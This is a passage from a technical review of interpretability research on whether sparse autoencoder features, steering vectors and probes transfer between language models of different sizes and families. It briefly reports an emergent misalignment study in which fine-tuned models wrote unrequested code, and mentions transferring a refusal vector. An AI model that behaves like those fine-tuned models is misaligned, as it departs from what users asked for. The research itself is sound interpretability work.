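Researchers usually train larger dictionaries for larger models, and larger dictionaries are less reproducible. The share of matched features could therefore fall as models grow, even if every feature of the small model existed in all the larger ones.

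Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the amount of training data instead of the seed. They used the same definition of a shared entry and compared each SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens:

| Training tokens | Newer type (BatchTopK), 16,000 entries | Older type (ReLU), 65,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
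| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The SAEs rebuilt the model's activations nearly as well with 25 million tokens as with 500 million. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found reproducible features, and two dictionaries aren't necessarily comparable just because both rebuild their model's activations well.

The disagreement may arise because the model has a definite set of features and each SAE finds only some of them. The unmatched entries with clear meanings fit this explanation, and if it is right, training more SAEs would help. Alternatively, there may be no uniquely correct set. Paulo and Belrose lean toward this view and call an SAE's features a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model uses.

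A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), supports a version of the second explanation. As Ghosh and colleagues summarise it, the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. This is like two people drawing different axes on the same sheet of paper. If this is right, it makes more sense to look for the same subspace in the large model than for the same individual feature.

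Researchers can still study a feature that they can define by its inputs. For example, they can test for "this text is in French" with a probe and an intervention, whether or not an SAE has a separate feature for French. The problem mainly affects attempts to count how many of a small model's features recur in a larger one.

To count shared features, it would help most to train a second SAE on the small model with a different seed. If 40% of the entries in the first SAE's dictionary had a match in the second SAE and 20% had a match in the large model's, the low reproducibility of SAEs could account for most of the failures to match. We can't make this calculation with existing figures, because Lan and colleagues match entries by their activations, while Paulo and Belrose match them by their directions. Lan and colleagues did compare two seeds on Pythia 70M with their own method and got an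 average SVCCA score of just 0.376 between the same layers. But they trained those SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the SAEs in their main experiments.

### When one feature becomes several

Even reliable SAEs can represent the same information at different levels of detail. Lieberum and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which an entry in a small SAE's dictionary seems to break into several specialised entries in a larger one. For example, a single entry for animals might be replaced by separate entries for dogs, cats, birds and fish.

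This is a particular problem for one-to-one matching. Suppose the animal entry fires on a share p of all tokens, and the larger dictionary has k equally common entries that divide these tokens between them without overlap. If each entry is either on or off, the correlation between the animal entry and one of the specialised entries is

r = √((1 − p)/(k − p)) ≈ 1/√k

for a rare feature. With four kinds of animal it is about 0.5, and with more than 100 it falls below the cutoff of 0.1 that Lan and colleagues use. The sum of the specialised entries would match the animal entry perfectly, but a method that compares single entries can't detect that.

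When the splitting runs in the opposite direction, with separate animals in the small model's dictionary and the general entry in the large model's, the entries for dogs, cats, birds and fish all match that general entry. Step 4 of the matching procedure then removes them, even though each one has a sensible counterpart. Lan and colleagues also report scores without this step, which were slightly lower but still well above the random baseline.

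Equal dictionary sizes don't solve the problem. If Gemma-2-9B represents more features than Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary of 16,384 entries may describe the smaller model in fine detail and the larger one coarsely. Giving the larger model more entries might correct this, but nobody knows how many more it needs, and the extra entries may represent combinations of features already in the dictionary rather than new features.

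A specialised entry can also replace a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose mention a dictionary with an entry for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general entry may then fail to activate on "lion", although lion starts with L. Two SAEs can both contain the general feature but miss different words, which lowers the correlation between the two versions of the feature. Matching groups of entries instead of single ones, or comparing SAEs at several dictionary sizes, would avoid some of these errors. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs with 16,000 to 524,000 entries for one middle layer of each of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, which would allow a comparison across dictionary sizes.

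### Regressing one dictionary on another

Bello and colleagues skipped the matching when they predicted Gemma-2-2B's dictionary from Gemma-2-9B's. As the previous section explained, their error of about 114 is what we would expect from unrelated dictionaries if every direction has length 1. Gemma Scope's directions do have length 1, because Lieberum and colleagues rescaled them after every training update and their final conversion of the weights did not change the directions.

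The random matrices that Bello and colleagues used for comparison may just have had larger entries. If these came from a standard normal distribution, a common default, the error would be about

√((16,384 − 3,584) · 2,304) ≈ 5,431

Matching SAE entries by their order can work within one model when the SAEs share a starting point. DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched entries from two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and in two of them the entry has the same number in both dictionaries. With 65,000 entries, that would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. But the shared seed doesn't help match entries between the 2B and 9B models. Their coordinates are unrelated, so even identical starting weights would represent different features.

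A better test would first match the entries by their activations, then run the regression on the matched pairs. It would still need separate pairs for testing, because a regression on the larger model's 3,584 columns can fit any 3,300 pairs perfectly. Predicting the larger model's directions from the smaller model's 2,304 columns would explain about 70% of the variance even if the directions were unrelated.

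### Moving a dictionary into a larger model

Chen and colleagues avoided the matching problem by using their fitted maps to transfer a whole SAE. For each state of the large model, they map it down into the small model's space, apply the small model's SAE, and map the result back up. Since the maps are affine, these three steps amount to a single new SAE for the large model:

new encoder = P↓E and new decoder = DP↑

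Here P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the two maps, the columns of E are the original encoder directions, and the rows of D are the decoder directions. The offsets change too. The entries keep their order, so each entry from the small model has a specific candidate match in the large one.

Without any further training, the transferred SAEs worked better than random ones but much worse than the originals did in their own models:

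| Models | Variance unexplained, original | Variance unexplained, transferred | Added prediction loss, original | Added prediction loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The last two columns show how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its own state.

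The round trip in the previous section mapped the large model's states down and back up without an SAE. For Gemma, this added 0.30 to the loss, and the small model's SAE added 0.50 in its own model. These sum to 0.80, close to the 0.85 added by the transferred SAE. For GPT-2, the same sum is only 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, but the transferred SAE added 0.96.

This is probably because Chen and colleagues trained the maps to undo each other. The downward map can store information about GPT-2 medium's state in any form the upward map can recover, even one that GPT-2 small never uses. An SAE trained on GPT-2 small's own states will discard much of that information, so the nearly lossless round trip overstates how well the small model's features describe the large model.

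A transferred dictionary is still a useful starting point for training a new one. On Pythia 160M, an SAE that started from the transferred weights needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one that started from random weights. Fitting the maps took only about 1% as much computation as training the SAE. The saving assumes that the small model's SAE already exists, and for small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more computation than it saves. The faster training is also only indirect evidence of shared features, since starting from any directions along which the activations vary a lot might speed up training.

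Chen and colleagues then tested whether transferred entries still detect the same concepts. For each labelled dataset, they chose up to 50 entries that best distinguished its two classes in Pythia 70M. They trained a classifier on those entries and applied it to the transferred versions in Pythia 160M. It clearly beat chance on most of the eight datasets but did poorly on programming languages and human languages. When they retrained only the classifier on the larger model, its accuracy came close to that achieved with an SAE made for that model. So the entries often still contained the information, even when its strength had changed too much for the old classifier to work.

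### Which features survive the transfer?

To compare types of features, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar but changing to an unrelated meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called an entry structural if it fired somewhere in the original and in all five rewrites, and semantic otherwise. An entry for the last comma in a list would be structural, while one for food would be semantic.

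They then estimated how much each entry contributed to predicting the correct next token by multiplying its activation by its direct effect on that token's score. They measured transfer as the correlation between these contributions in the small and large models. In GPT-2, structural entries transferred fairly consistently. Semantic entries were more divided, with many near the top of the range and many near the bottom. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed a similar pattern.

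Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings, while the directions for grammar stay similar. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that structural features fire more often and so affect the average error more when the maps are fitted. A rare semantic feature could exist in both models and still transfer badly because the map was fitted on few examples of it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing structural and semantic features that fire equally often, or by fitting the map on text that contains the rare features.

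A few entries also kept their role inside the network after transfer. Chen and colleagues found two in GPT-2 small that resemble Gurnee and colleagues' confidence neurons. Both have large norms and write mostly along directions that barely affect the scores of individual tokens, and they kept these properties in GPT-2 medium. Another entry turned off an attention head in GPT-2 small, and its transferred version turned off a head in GPT-2 medium. But the transferred version also activated a head in the larger model, which the researchers could not explain, so one matching effect does not show that a feature does the same job in both models.

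### Training one dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train a single dictionary on several models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. For two models A and B, a crosscoder computes one list of strengths from both states and rebuilds each state from it:

z = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b)

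h_A ≈ D_A z and h_B ≈ D_B z

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column i of D_A and column i of D_B are the two models' directions for the same entry. If one of these columns is close to zero, only the other model seems to have the feature. Feature splitting is less of a problem here because both models have to use the same level of detail.

However, joint training can create the agreement it is supposed to measure. Both models share the list z by construction, and the sparsity penalty is lower when one active entry explains two things than when two entries do. Suppose model A has a feature for Paris and model B has one for France but not for Paris. The two concepts often occur together, so the crosscoder may merge them into a single entry that looks shared.

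In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a dictionary work with one model at a time. They trained it on four base models with around a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, all four models jointly determine which entries are active, and in the other half one randomly selected model determines this for all of them. The training also requires each model's entry strengths to rebuild the other models' states.

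When each model chose its own entries, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% that separate SAEs explained. Across models, the strengths of corresponding entries in the shared dictionary correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of entries matched afterwards between separate SAEs.

The 96.6% is less informative about shared features than it sounds, because each model still has its own directions for every entry and the training directly rewards choosing the same entries with similar strengths. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tested whether entries have the same meaning across models, which the training doesn't reward. They generated a description for each entry and measured how well it separated texts that activate the entry from texts that don't. About 17% of entries had a description that scored at least 0.9 out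 of 1 in at least one model. For those entries, the same description averaged 0.85 across the four models. This is good evidence that some entries have shared meanings, but it leaves out most of the dictionary.

The entries' effects agreed less closely. Ognev and colleagues scored each labelled entry by how well its direction matched the tokens that activate it and the tokens it promotes. These scores had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48 across pairs of models. The researchers conclude that the models share the entries' meanings more than the computations that use them.

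In a stronger test, Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze the choice of entries those models had learned, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model then reached 97% to 98% of its own SAE's performance. The original training didn't involve this model, so it can't have shaped the entries to suit it. But the new encoder still learns from the entries that the other models choose for the same text. A good control would be to attach an untrained network in the same way, to show how much a flexible encoder and decoder can achieve without any learned features to share.

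SharedSAE varies the model family rather than the size. Its four original models each have close to a billion parameters, and the largest model the team later attached has about 2 billion. The method doesn't require models of similar size, and separate SAEs already exist for a wider range of sizes. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Researchers could freeze a dictionary trained on the smallest model, attach the largest model to it, and measure how much of the larger model's activations the dictionary leaves unexplained.

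## Do steering vectors from a small model work in a larger one?

Steering vectors from a small model often work in a larger one, but usually less well than vectors built in the larger model, and some lose their effect completely. Few experiments have tested this, and they differ in how they fit the map between the two models' activations and how they measure the effect. The results also depend on applying the map correctly, which is done differently for steering vectors and probes.

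### Steering vectors and probes need different rules

Suppose one affine map turns model A's states into model B's, and a second map, fitted separately, goes back:

h_B ≈ M(A→B) h_A + b

h_A ≈ M(B→A) h_B + c

A steering vector δ is a difference between two states, so the offset b cancels and only the matrix acts on it:

δ_B = M(A→B) δ

A probe w gives A's state the score w·h_A. For a state of model B, mapped back into A's space, the score is w·(M(B→A) h_B + c). Apart from a constant that raises every score equally, this is the same as scoring h_B directly with

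w_B = M(B→A)ᵀ w

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) call these two rules the steering law and the probe law in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, and Chen and colleagues use the same rules.

For a small example, let the forward map send (x, y) to (x, 2y, 0), and let the reverse map send (x, y, z) to (x, y/2). As a steering vector, the direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 2, 0). As a probe, it gives the score x + y in model A. A state (x, y, z) in model B corresponds to (x, y/2) in A, so its score is x + y/2, and the probe for B is (1, 0.5, 0). The cosine similarity between the two results is

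(1·1 + 2·0.5) / (√5 · √1.25) = 0.8

The two vectors differ because model B stores the second coordinate at twice the scale. A steering vector's second coordinate therefore has to be twice as large to have the same effect, and a probe has to give that coordinate half the weight. With both rules applied, adding (1, 2, 0) in B raises the probe's score by 2, just as adding (1, 1) does in A. If the map were a pure rotation, both rules would give the same vector.

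The example also shows the risk of keeping the offset, as Bello and colleagues do in their published formula. If the offset were (0, 0, 5), the opposite vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would become (1, 2, 5) and (−1, −2, 5). These have a cosine similarity of 0.67, so steering towards a behaviour and steering away from it would push the model in similar directions. How much this matters for real vectors depends on the offset's length relative to that of the mapped vector.

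Neither rule determines how strongly to steer. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker study, a typical state has a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Researchers therefore usually keep only the direction of the source vector, rescaling it to length 1 and choosing a new strength in the target model.

### Answering in another language

Chen and colleagues used their maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to carry vectors that change the language of a model's answers. For each of 20 languages, they subtracted the mean state on English text from the mean state on the same kind of text in that language, using proceedings of the European Parliament. They then set the state's component along this vector to a fixed value:

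h′ = h + (z − h·v) v

Here v has length 1, and z is the average component along v on text in the target language. The method recomputes z in the larger model, so it still requires running that model on some text in each language.

They tested the vectors on 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language, and used software to identify the language of each answer. Without steering, the 9B model used the target language in at most 1% of its answers. The table shows ten of the 20 languages:

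| Language | 2B with its own vector | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the 2B model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 42% | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 9% | 62% |
| Italian | 69% | 7% | 56% |
| Dutch | 67% | 9% | 53% |

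Steering toward German transferred almost perfectly, while steering toward Czech did not transfer at all. The experiment had no random-direction control, but a random vector would be very unlikely to make a model answer in German, so the successes are convincing.

For the last four languages, the 9B model's own vectors barely worked, while the vectors transferred from the 2B model kept about four fifths of their original effect. A model's own vector is therefore not always an upper limit on how well a transferred one can work. The 9B model's French vector did contain a French direction, because it produced French 77% of the time when Chen and colleagues mapped it into the 2B model. Perhaps it also contained something that interfered with steering in the 9B model, and the mapping removed it.

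These cases make the average misleading. Over all 20 languages, carried vectors produced the right language in 22% of answers and native ones in 32%, a recovery of about 70%. But more than half of the carried vectors' successes came from the four languages in which the native vector failed. Without those four languages, the averages are 13% and 37%, a recovery of about a third.

Chen and colleagues divide the carried vector's success rate by the native vector's and cap the ratio at 1. They find that the ratios for different languages cluster near 0 and 1, but some of these values mean little because the native vector hardly worked. In Romanian, the carried vector succeeded on about one prompt and the native vector on none, which counts as perfect transfer. In Latvian, neither vector ever succeeded, which counts as complete failure.

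Still, the ratio tended to be higher for languages more common in the web text used to fit the maps. This suggests that many of the failures came from the map rather than from the 9B model lacking the language, since its own Greek and Czech vectors worked well. Mapping from the 9B model to the 2B model was somewhat more successful. The mapped vectors produced the right language in 29% of the 2B model's answers, compared with 54% for the 2B model's own vectors. For Greek, the mapped vectors reached 48%.

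The team also tried vectors for following formatting instructions, using the chat versions of both models. Transfer from small to large was generally weak, and no transferred vector did better than the native one. They suspect the map was the problem again. They built these vectors from the last token of each prompt, where a chat model's state reflects special formatting markers, but fitted the map on web text without those markers. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of prompts, so their vectors were noisy before the transfer.

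### Steering topics and multiple-choice answers

Bello and colleagues tested other behaviours in the same two Gemma models. They fitted their maps on ten million tokens, mostly from The Pile, a large public text collection. The maps they list link layer 20 of one model to layer 20 of the other, as in their dictionary comparison.

Bello and colleagues first tested entries for capital letters, dogs and French from Gemma-2-2B's SAE dictionary. With the dog vector, the 9B model continued an unrelated sentence with "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!" The researchers compared two ways of transferring an entry to the 9B model. One mapped it from the 2B model's residual stream, and the other used a map fitted directly from the SAE's list of strengths to the 9B model's state. The second worked better, which they expected because recovering the strengths from the residual stream can lose information.

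However, the second method hardly transfers a direction from the small model. The regression learns how the 9B model's state changes when a given entry becomes more active and the others stay the same. The small model and its SAE only label which tokens involve dogs, while the direction comes from the large model's own activations. This method also isn't limited to 2,304 dimensions, as a map from the smaller residual stream is. It is useful for finding steering vectors, but it provides weaker evidence that the two models represent dogs in corresponding directions.

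The second test used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions and tendencies, such as whether it would prefer an immediate reward. For each question, the researchers measured

propensity = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. They steered the 9B model once with its own vector and once with the carried one, then correlated the two sets of propensities across questions. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for preferring immediate rewards to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching.

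These correlations would be high even if the carried vector did nothing. Suppose three questions have propensities of −2, 0 and 2 without steering. The native vector raises them all by 3, to 1, 3 and 5, and the carried vector leaves them unchanged. The correlation between the two sets of results is 1, because both keep the original differences between the questions.

Bello and colleagues also report the mean squared difference between the two runs, which would detect this failure. It was between 0.005 and 0.096, so the propensities typically differed by 0.07 to 0.31. That is good agreement if the native vector moved the propensities by 3, but not if it moved them by 0.3. Comparing the native run with an unsteered run, or with one steered by a random vector of the same length, would distinguish these cases, but the steering tests do not include a random control.

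They also found that a refusal vector carried between the chat versions of the two models, in either direction, had about the same effect as the native one. In all these tests, there is better evidence that carried vectors change the 9B model's behaviour than that they match the native ones.

### Probes and steering vectors in the same models

Chen and colleagues also transferred ordinary linear probes. They trained the probes on Pythia 70M's states, then tested them on Pythia 160M's states after mapping those into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia 160M. This looks better than the steering results for language, but the two experiments used different models and concepts.

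Sadeghi and Becker made the comparison with the same models and concepts. Their models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, are similar in size but come from different families, so their comparison is evidence about affine maps in general more than about model size. The concepts were truthfulness, tested on answers to questions about common misconceptions, and sentiment, tested on Yelp reviews.

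They first showed that the best probe and the best steering vector differ even within one model. The difference of means, Δμ, ignores how much the texts vary within each class. A probe improves if it gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance. A small λ takes full account of this variation, while a very large λ makes w point along Δμ. In all three models and for both concepts, the best steering vectors had a larger λ than the best probes. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ.

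Sadeghi and Becker compared all vectors at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, one vector might look better only because it disrupted the model more.

Next they fitted maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts and carried a good probe by the probe rule and Δμ by the steering rule. They scored probes by how well they rank positive examples above negative ones, with 0.5 for guessing. The table shows the share of the target's own above-chance score that the carried probe kept, and the share of the native steering effect that the carried vector reproduced:

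| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% in all 12 cases. Steering vectors kept less than probes in 11 of them, the exception being sentiment from Llama to Qwen. The researchers had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. By those criteria, both the probe and the steering vector transferred strongly in two cases, the probe transferred strongly and the steering vector weakly in only one, and the other nine were inconclusive. The researchers therefore describe the difference between probes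 and steering vectors as a tendency.

Part of the difference comes from how Sadeghi and Becker score probes. The target models' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. A probe that scores 0.97 can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still score about 0.90, keeping 84% of its advantage over guessing. When they measured the separation directly, carried probes kept only 65% to 79% of it. In nine of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness, this was still more than the steering vectors kept.

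The maps may also explain some of the loss in steering. They predicted 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's states on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The 12 cases also provide less evidence than 12 independent ones would, because they all come from the same three models. Anything unusual about Gemma affects eight of them.

The difference between probes and steering vectors was clearer for a third concept, questions that a model can't answer. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for this concept and used it to make the models say "I don't know" more often. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance score. Transferred steering vectors reproduced 30% to 79% of the native vector's increase in "I don't know" answers on questions that the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently.

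This pattern makes sense if a probe tolerates more error in its direction than a steering vector does. A probe can use anything that correlates with the concept, including properties that don't affect the model's answers. A steering vector has to change whatever the answers depend on, and any part of it that points elsewhere adds side effects without helping.

A transferred vector can also work without resembling the target model's own, so a low cosine similarity does not show that a transfer failed. Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. These had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-of-means vector, but they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Gemma's own vector was a poor probe for sentiment, which suggests that most of its length has little to do with sentiment.

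The wrong rule did much more damage in some models than in others. Probes transferred into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17% of their above-chance score. Steering vectors transferred out of Gemma with the probe rule had between −13% and 7% of the native effect. Between Llama and Qwen, steering vectors transferred with the wrong rule still had 39% to 85% of the native effect.

### Maps from the output vocabulary

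Researchers can also fit a map without running either model on any text. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fit it to the models' output heads, which score each token by the dot product of its vector u with the final state. For 100,000 tokens that both models share, Lee and colleagues found the matrix A that best satisfies

A u_S ≈ u_T

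where u_S and u_T are the token's vectors in the source and target. They then used A to carry steering vectors from the middle layers.

They expected this to work for two reasons. First, in most models of the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the cosine similarities between tokens' output vectors followed nearly the same pattern at every size. Second, each layer adds to the residual stream, so part of a vector from a middle layer can reach the output unchanged. For example, when they reversed Llama 3 8B's vector for preferring immediate rewards and mapped it into the 3B model, the closest output vectors in the 3B model included those for "Wait" and "waiting".

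Lee and colleagues transferred vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards, from the 1B and 3B models to the 8B model. Each test question offered two answers, such as a million dollars today or a billion dollars in a year. In most cases, changing the strength of a transferred vector shifted the 8B model's preferences much as changing the strength of its own vector did. In GPT-2, transferred vectors usually reduced toxic text about as much as the model's own vectors on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce it. Lee and colleagues present these results as graphs without effect sizes, so the results are better evidence that transferred vectors work in the same direction than that they recover any particular share of the effect.

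The success is a little surprising, because output vectors are readouts. A map fitted to them should therefore carry probes, not steering vectors. If both models give every token the same score, then u_S·h_S = (A u_S)·h_T, and so

h_S = Aᵀ h_T

The correct steering vector for the target satisfies Aᵀδ_T = δ_S. Lee and colleagues use δ_T = A δ_S, which satisfies this only if AᵀA is the identity, meaning that A preserves lengths and angles. A multiple of the identity would also work, because they choose the steering strength separately. In the example from the start of this section, their method maps (1, 1) to (1, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 2, 0).

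In these families, the angles between output vectors are similar across model sizes, which suggests that A is close to a rotation. This may be why the shortcut works. The angles were less similar in Gemma 2, so the same method would be more likely to fail there.

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LM-Steer, an older method that relies on the same assumption. LM-Steer learns a matrix W and replaces each output vector u with u + εWu. This has the same effect as adding εWᵀh to the final state h, so the steering vector depends on h. To transfer W to another model, Han, Xu and colleagues fit a map H from the target's output vectors to the source's and use HᵀWH. This assumes that H also maps the target's final states to the source's.

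Han and colleagues trained a matrix to reduce toxic text in GPT-2 large, then transferred it to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. Toxicity fell in all of them. The smallest GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 without steering, 0.296 with its own matrix and 0.307 with the transferred one. The transferred matrix therefore achieved about 95% of the reduction that the model's own matrix did, but this transfer was from a large model to a small one. For the whole range of models, Han and colleagues say only that the matrix partly kept its effect. They also note that the method mainly controls wording. Toxicity is a favourable test for such a method, since avoiding certain words reduces it considerably.

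### One direction in models of up to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes, applying a single direction from Qwen3-1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models. The direction reduces how often a model stops to check its own reasoning. To build it, Vitenko trained one model to describe Qwen3-1.7B's activations in words and another to rebuild activations from descriptions. One solution to a maths problem had 35 places where the model was about to write something like "Wait". For each place, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted a normal next step instead, then rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions. The direction is the average difference between the two rebuilt activations.

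During reasoning, the method adds this direction N at paragraph breaks:

h′ = h + α|h| N

At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the state itself, so this is a very strong intervention. Vitenko fitted affine maps to the larger models and chose α separately for each. The table shows the results on 400 maths questions, with accuracy on 128 harder competition problems in the last column:

| Model | Strength α | Tokens saved | Tokens saved by a random direction, mapped the same way | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in accuracy on competition problems (points) |
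|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | – | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −6.6% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −7.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −3.5% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions made the answers longer, so neither the map nor the steering strength explains why the transferred direction shortened them. The random result for the 235B model comes from a separate set of questions. These results are good evidence that a direction can keep its effect in a model with about 140 times as many parameters.

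The savings are similar across model sizes partly because of how Vitenko chose the steering strength, α. Among the values that kept accuracy within a set limit on practice questions, Vitenko took the one whose savings were closest to those of the 1.7B source model. The similarity therefore does not show that the effect is equally strong at every size.

The carried direction also saved more tokens than a difference-of-means vector built in the 8B model, which saved 26.7%. However, the two vectors come from different methods, and nobody built the edited-description vector directly in the larger models. For a fairer comparison, Vitenko also built a difference-of-means vector in the 1.7B model and carried it into the 8B model, where it saved 22.0%, about 82% of what the 8B model's own vector saved.

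The losses on competition problems show that the side effects transfer as well. The direction probably removes some useful checks, although Vitenko's tests can't rule out other kinds of damage. The source model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at these problems.

### Nonlinear maps, and no map at all

Affine maps are convenient because they convert a steering vector into the same target-model vector whatever state we add it to. With a nonlinear map f, adding a steering vector δ to a state h changes the target's state by f(h + δ) − f(h), which depends on h. If f squares its input, for example, moving from 1 to 2 changes the output by 3, while moving from 2 to 3 changes it by 5. The researcher then has to calculate a new vector for each state or use an average.

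Bello and colleagues say that *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) transferred steering vectors mainly with nonlinear autoencoders and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. It also trained the maps on the same data it used to build the steering vectors. This should help the transfer, because the maps are fitted to examples of the behaviour in both models, but it makes success weaker evidence that a general map between the models would work. Huang and colleagues (2025) were more positive about linear maps and reported that vectors from smaller models could control larger ones.

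A researcher can add one model's steering vector to another model of the same width without first mapping it, as Sinii and colleagues (2025) did. This should fail for models trained separately, because their coordinates are unrelated. It is more likely to work when both models start from the same pretrained weights, since further training may leave most of the coordinates unchanged. The method is therefore useful for moving a vector between a base model and its chat version, but not between a 2B model and a 9B one.

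## What decides whether a carried vector works?

In the experiments so far, the carried vector for German worked well in Gemma-2-9B, while the one for Czech did nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from the text researchers use to fit the map. If that text doesn't make the models' states vary along a vector, the regression can't learn which vector it corresponds to in the other model.

The main evidence for this explanation dates from November 2026. Earlier that year, three reports had pointed to other obstacles: a lack of specificity, small models, and differences between subject areas.

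### Reports that conflict

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In this study, the models wrote code when the prompt didn't call for any. Each model did this on 4 of 115 prompts before fine-tuning and on 43 to 76 afterwards.

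For each fine-tuned model, Syed calculated the mean state minus that of the original model, then subtracted this vector while the fine-tuned model answered. This removed the code from between 21 and 51 answers. In three of the four models, random vectors of the same length changed at most two answers. Syed then used ridge regression to carry the vectors between the models. In six of the 12 ordered pairs, the carried vector removed code from between 13 and 46 answers, but in each of these pairs a random vector of the same length removed it from at least half as many.

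The strength of the intervention may explain this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, random vectors the same length as the native one did almost nothing, while random vectors the same length as the one from Gemma-2-2B removed code from at least 22 answers. Both sets had arbitrary directions in the same layer of the same model, so the carried vector was probably much longer than the native one. Syed also changed only the last prompt token's state at the final layer. No later layer uses that state, so the vector can directly affect only the first token of the answer. A large change in almost any direction could alter that token, and an answer that starts differently may never include the code. The same carried vectors might have had a more specific effect at lower strength.

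Agarwal (2026) reported more positive results in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*. According to Armstrong and colleagues, vectors carried between architectures worked for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters, but less well in smaller ones. Pinto (2026) writes in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* that Agarwal measured success by a win rate at a chosen steering strength.

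In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps that translate the internal states of five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters into those of four models with 1 to 3.8 billion. When the larger model answered a question correctly and the smaller one didn't, they blended the larger model's translated state into the smaller one's. At best, this corrected 14% to 50% of these wrong answers on TruthfulQA and 8.5% to 43% on GSM8K, depending on the pair of models. Each figure is the highest from 128 combinations of layers and strengths, so luck probably contributed.

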